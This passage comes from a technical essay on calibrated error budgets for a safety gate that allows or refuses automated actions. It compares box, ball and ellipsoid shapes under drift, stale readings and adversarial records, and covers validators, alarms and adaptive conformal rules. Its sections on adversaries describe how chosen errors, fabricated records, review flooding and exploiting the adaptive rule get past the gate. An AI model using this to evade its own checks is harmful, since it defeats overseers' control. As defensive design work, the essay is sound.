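For the box, the five unchanged fields all stay within their widths with probability 0.95^(5/6), or 95.8%. The changed field's width was 2.63 standard deviations but is only 0.88 of the new, larger standard deviation, and a Gaussian error stays within that width 61.9% of the time. The probability that all six fields stay within their widths is therefore 59%. For the ellipsoid, the squared score becomes a chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom plus nine times a squared standard Gaussian. Numerical integration gives a 62% chance that this sum stays below the calibrated threshold of 12.59. Both shapes measure each field in its own scale, so the results are the same whichever field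 changes.

The ball tolerates drift much better in a quiet field than in a noisy one. When a quiet field drifts, its standard deviation rises from 0.0097 to 0.029, about the same as a noisy field's before drift, and the ball's radius of 0.080 still extends 2.8 standard deviations along it. The ball was wider than the quiet field needed, and the extra room absorbs most of the drift. A noisy field has no such room, and drift raises its standard deviation to 0.084, which exceeds the radius.

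The extra autonomy from per-field scales relies on quiet fields staying quiet. For a limit on one quiet field, the box allows any action with a margin of at least 0.026, while the ball requires 0.080. The extra actions that the box allows, with margins between those two values, are the ones that a larger error in that field is most likely to make unsafe. If errors in that field grow, the chance that an action that only just passes will break the limit rises from 0.4% to 19% under the box, from 0.02% to 12% under the ellipsoid, and from practically zero to 0.3% under the ball.

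The loss of coverage can also overstate the danger. When a condition weights all six fields equally, an action that only just passes still has less than a 0.1% chance of violating it after the quiet field's errors triple, under any of the three shapes, because that field contributes so little to the sum. An engineer who chooses per-field scales should watch most closely the quiet fields that have their own limits in the policy.

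### What fell outside CAGE's budget

Delattre and colleagues measured several ways that real or injected errors exceed the declared budget. They used only the ball, so it's unclear how the box or the ellipsoid would have performed.

A card's record can change after it is read, so an older reading may be wrong. When this error was measured on real payment transactions, its 95th percentile passed the declared radius of 0.10 after about 10 seconds, although there were few observations at such short intervals. Measurements over longer periods follow.

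| Age of the reading | 95th percentile of the error | False allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

More than half of the error at 120 days is already there after one minute, so a freshness limit of an hour or a day achieves little. A second set of measurements gives 3–5% false allows for readings 30 to 90 seconds old, higher than the 1.8% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both sets support recomputing the scores at the moment of decision, as Delattre and colleagues recommend. Among the limits under a minute with enough data, they found none that kept false allows below 1%.

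Other faults produce errors that no reasonable budget could contain. The radius of 0.10 contained 99.8% of the errors from small numerical jitter and 97.4% of those from inconsistent rescaling, but a much smaller share of those from the next three faults. The last two columns give the share of allowed actions that each fault made unsafe.

| Fault | Errors within the radius | Finance | System monitoring |
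|---|---|---|---|
| Stale cached value | about 64% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Schema change that puts values in the wrong fields | 13–18% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Two records sharing a cache key | at most 2% | 32.5% | 24.4% |

In the last case, the gate reads a record that belongs to a different customer or machine. Covering 95% of such errors would take a radius of about 1.2, but many of the fields only range from 0 to 1, so a gate with that budget would refuse nearly everything. The sensible defence, which no choice of shape can replace, is to check that the record has the expected schema and belongs to the right customer or machine.

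The recalibration through Marble shows the same split. Escapes changed the engine's decision in 0.6% of cases for the covered faults and 20.7% for the rest, a figure that combines 10.3% for schema changes and 31% for shared cache keys.

The 0.6% figure is an average over different kinds of fault. For stale cached values, the 95th percentile of the error was 0.105, twice the calibrated radius of 0.052, and 2.0% of cases escaped and changed a decision. The other covered faults had almost no such escapes, which kept the average low. If stale values become more common, the average rises even if no fault gets worse. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general effect, in which coverage falls when the mix shifts towards groups with high scores and rises when it shifts towards groups with low scores.

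Moving a calibrated system to a new population can be much more damaging. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conformal sets for predictions of chronic kidney disease, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 97% on data like the calibration set and 22–25% on patients from another source. Those sets contain diagnoses rather than numerical errors, but they have the same guarantee and depend on the same assumption. An engineer who reuses one bank's budget at another bank takes a similar risk.

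### An adversary chooses the error

Calibration treats errors as random draws, most of which are harmless even when they fall outside the budget. An adversary who can alter the record will choose an error in a harmful direction.

Suppose an action only just passes one condition under a ball in six fields, and an error is 10% longer than the radius. If the error's direction is random, it makes the action unsafe about 0.2% of the time, because it has to lie within 25 degrees of the worst direction, but an adversary who chooses the direction succeeds every time. This is why errors of length 0.11 caused false allows in the fixed-radius test described earlier. The exact gate allows an action when the nearest unsafe record is more than 0.10 away, so the measured rates of 4.6% and 8.3% are the shares of allowed actions whose nearest unsafe record was between 0.10 and 0.11 away.

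The adversary also chooses the size of the error and how often it occurs, so a budget that covers 95% of past faults may cover none of the errors in an attack. The gate's protection comes from validation, meaning checks on the record that an attacker can't get around. In Delattre and colleagues' design, integrity and freshness checks enforce the budget against attackers, while calibration only measures the error that remains from ordinary faults after those checks.

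Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has already been attacked, because an altered input can be just as certifiable as a clean one. Their argument concerns classifiers, but Delattre and colleagues' test shows the same thing for a gate, which they fed fabricated records at increasing distances from the truth. The gate refused all of them up to a distance of 0.2, allowed 28% at 0.4, and allowed every one in the most extreme case. More extreme fabrications were more likely to pass because they placed the record further inside the safe region.

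Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where an attack can and can't succeed, and they recommend giving access only to trusted users. The same risk applies to the counterexample that a gate's exact test can produce when it refuses an action. A human reviewer needs to see it, but the person requesting the payment shouldn't.

An attacker who can't cause a false allow may still overwhelm the reviewers. When Delattre and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks records close to the policy's limits, the share of decisions sent to review rose from 41% to 99%, with no false allows. Limiting the number of requests per source brought reviews down to 37%, but only by dropping 84% of the attacker's requests. Cutting the radius to 0.02 reduced reviews to 75% but left 24% residual exposure. A long review queue may be what the attacker wants, so shrinking the budget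 in response is a poor idea.

### Limits that a validator can enforce

To enforce a budget, a validator has to limit the error in a value, not just its range. A risk score can lie between 0 and 1 and still be off by 0.5. The validator needs something to compare the record with, such as a second reading from an independent source, or a signed value with a recent timestamp and a known rate of change.

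Such checks usually work field by field, which favours the weighted box. If validation guarantees that each error stays within its own width, the possible errors form exactly a box. Any budget that is safe against an adversary must contain the whole box, and a larger set can't have a smaller worst-case shift. So the box is at least as good as any other safe budget for every condition, including the sums of several fields for which the ellipsoid did better at equal coverage.

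In the six-field example, suppose validation enforces the calibrated widths of the box. To contain all the permitted errors, the ball then needs a radius of 0.135 instead of 0.080, and the ellipsoid needs a multiplier of 6.4 instead of 3.55. If an engineer enforces the box but certifies the smaller, calibrated ellipsoid, the certificate doesn't cover the corners of the box, and an attacker can choose errors there.

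A validator could instead enforce an ellipsoid if it had trustworthy second readings of all six fields. It would compute the joint score of the differences and reject any record that scores too high. The ellipsoid would then be exactly the set of differences that pass, so the argument would favor it over the box. But this check requires all six readings at once, while a box allows a different source and schedule for each field.

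The box is also the easiest shape to audit because it is a short list of ranges, such as "this score is never off by more than 0.07", which a supplier can agree to and an auditor can check one field at a time. With the true value of only one field, an auditor can prove some violations of a ball or an ellipsoid, but needs all six true values to confirm that an error lies inside either of them. When an error falls outside a box, the auditor can also name the field responsible, whereas six moderate errors may together fall outside an ellipsoid without any one of them standing out.

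All of this assumes that the validation code works. Delattre and colleagues corrupted fields in the component that builds the record, and the gate then treated the resulting record as valid. False allows rose from 0.25% with a 5% chance of corruption to 1.7% with a 40% chance.

### Checks to run in operation

Most of the necessary checks, like the original calibration, use a sample of records whose true values someone has established. The sample should be random and include refused actions, since errors may differ between passed and refused actions.

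- Measure the escape rate for each field as well as for the whole budget. In the drift example, the quiet field's own escape rate under the box jumps from 0.9% to 38% while the other five stay at 0.9%, which identifies the faulty field at once.
- Measure coverage separately for each tool, source, kind of fault and type of customer. With 100 audited errors in a group, the measured coverage varies by about two percentage points from chance alone, so small groups need patience or more audits.
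- Record the age of every reading at the moment of decision, and compare it with the ages in the calibration data. This needs no true values, so the gate can do it for every record and send any record past the limit to review.
- Recalibrate after known changes, such as a new tool version, a new data supplier or a changed schema, without waiting for the escape rate to rise.

A simple alarm can catch the worst drift. Suppose the engineer investigates whenever 4 or more of the latest 20 audited errors fall outside the budget. An intact budget with 95% coverage triggers this alarm in 1.6% of samples. After one quiet field's errors triple, the alarm goes off in 99% of samples under the box and 98% under the ellipsoid, but in only 13% under the ball. The ball loses less coverage, so counting these errors takes longer to reveal the problem. Whatever shape the gate uses, it's worth tracking each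 field's error in units of that field's own scale.

An alarm that the operator checks repeatedly needs a stricter design, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a betting method. Each new error gets a rank among the calibration scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The monitor starts with one unit of money, bets on the ranks, and raises an alarm if its money grows a hundredfold. The chance that this ever happens without a real change is at most 1%.

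In tests on three datasets, such monitors detected a harmful change after about 115 to 190 records on average. A method with a comparable guarantee that tracked only whether each outcome fell outside its set took about 475 to 810 records. Only records with known outcomes count, so a team that audits one decision in a hundred would wait for 11,500 decisions or more. The engineer can run a separate monitor for each of six fields at the same overall false-alarm rate by raising the threshold from 100 to 600.

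The period over which errors are measured also matters. Delattre and colleagues tested a running upper limit on false allows for a learned gate, computed from all audits since deployment. When the true rate jumped from 2% to 12%, the rule halted the system only after another 9,881 audits, because the long record of earlier audits kept the estimated rate low. They pair the rule with a detector that compares recent windows. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes another weakness of measuring from one fixed starting point, which is that deviations can cancel out if the errors alternately grow and shrink. Its statistic therefore uses the largest deviation over many blocks of time.

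### Adjusting the budget to new errors

Drift can also make a budget too large, which reduces autonomy rather than safety. *Green SARC* (2026), which studies limits on the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the gate would have rejected work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after every observation, restored coverage to 90.0%.

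The method comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It keeps a working escape rate αₜ, uses it to choose the radius from past scores, and updates it after each audited error by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after an escape and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.02, each escape lowers the working rate by 1.9 percentage points, which enlarges the budget, and each covered error raises it by 0.1 points. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the guarantee on the long-run escape rate, which needs no assumption about where the errors come from. With these settings, the escape rate over 10,000 audited errors is always within half a point of 5%.

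It's risky for a gate to rely on this rule because it guarantees only an average over time, and a cautious week doesn't undo an unsafe payment made the week before. An adversary can also exploit the rule. After 500 accurate records in a row, the working rate has climbed from 5% to 55%, so the budget covers only 45% of past errors, and the adversary can put the attack in the next record. It seems safer to let the rule enlarge the budget automatically but require a person's approval before shrinking it.

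The rule also changes only the radius, not the shape. In the drift example, restoring 95% coverage raises the box's multiplier from 2.63 to 5.88, and the margin required for a limit on an unchanged noisy field rises from 0.074 to 0.165. For the same limit, the ellipsoid's margin rises from 0.100 to 0.177, and the ball's only from 0.080 to 0.088. Drift in one field has made the budget too wide for all of them, and the per-field shapes now do much worse than the ball.

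Re-estimating the scales avoids this. The multipliers return to 2.63 and 3.55, and only conditions that involve the changed field need more margin. The engineer needs enough new errors to estimate that field's scale, and then separate data to estimate the radius. Until those audits are complete, the gate can use the enlarged budget or send every action that depends on the changed field to review.
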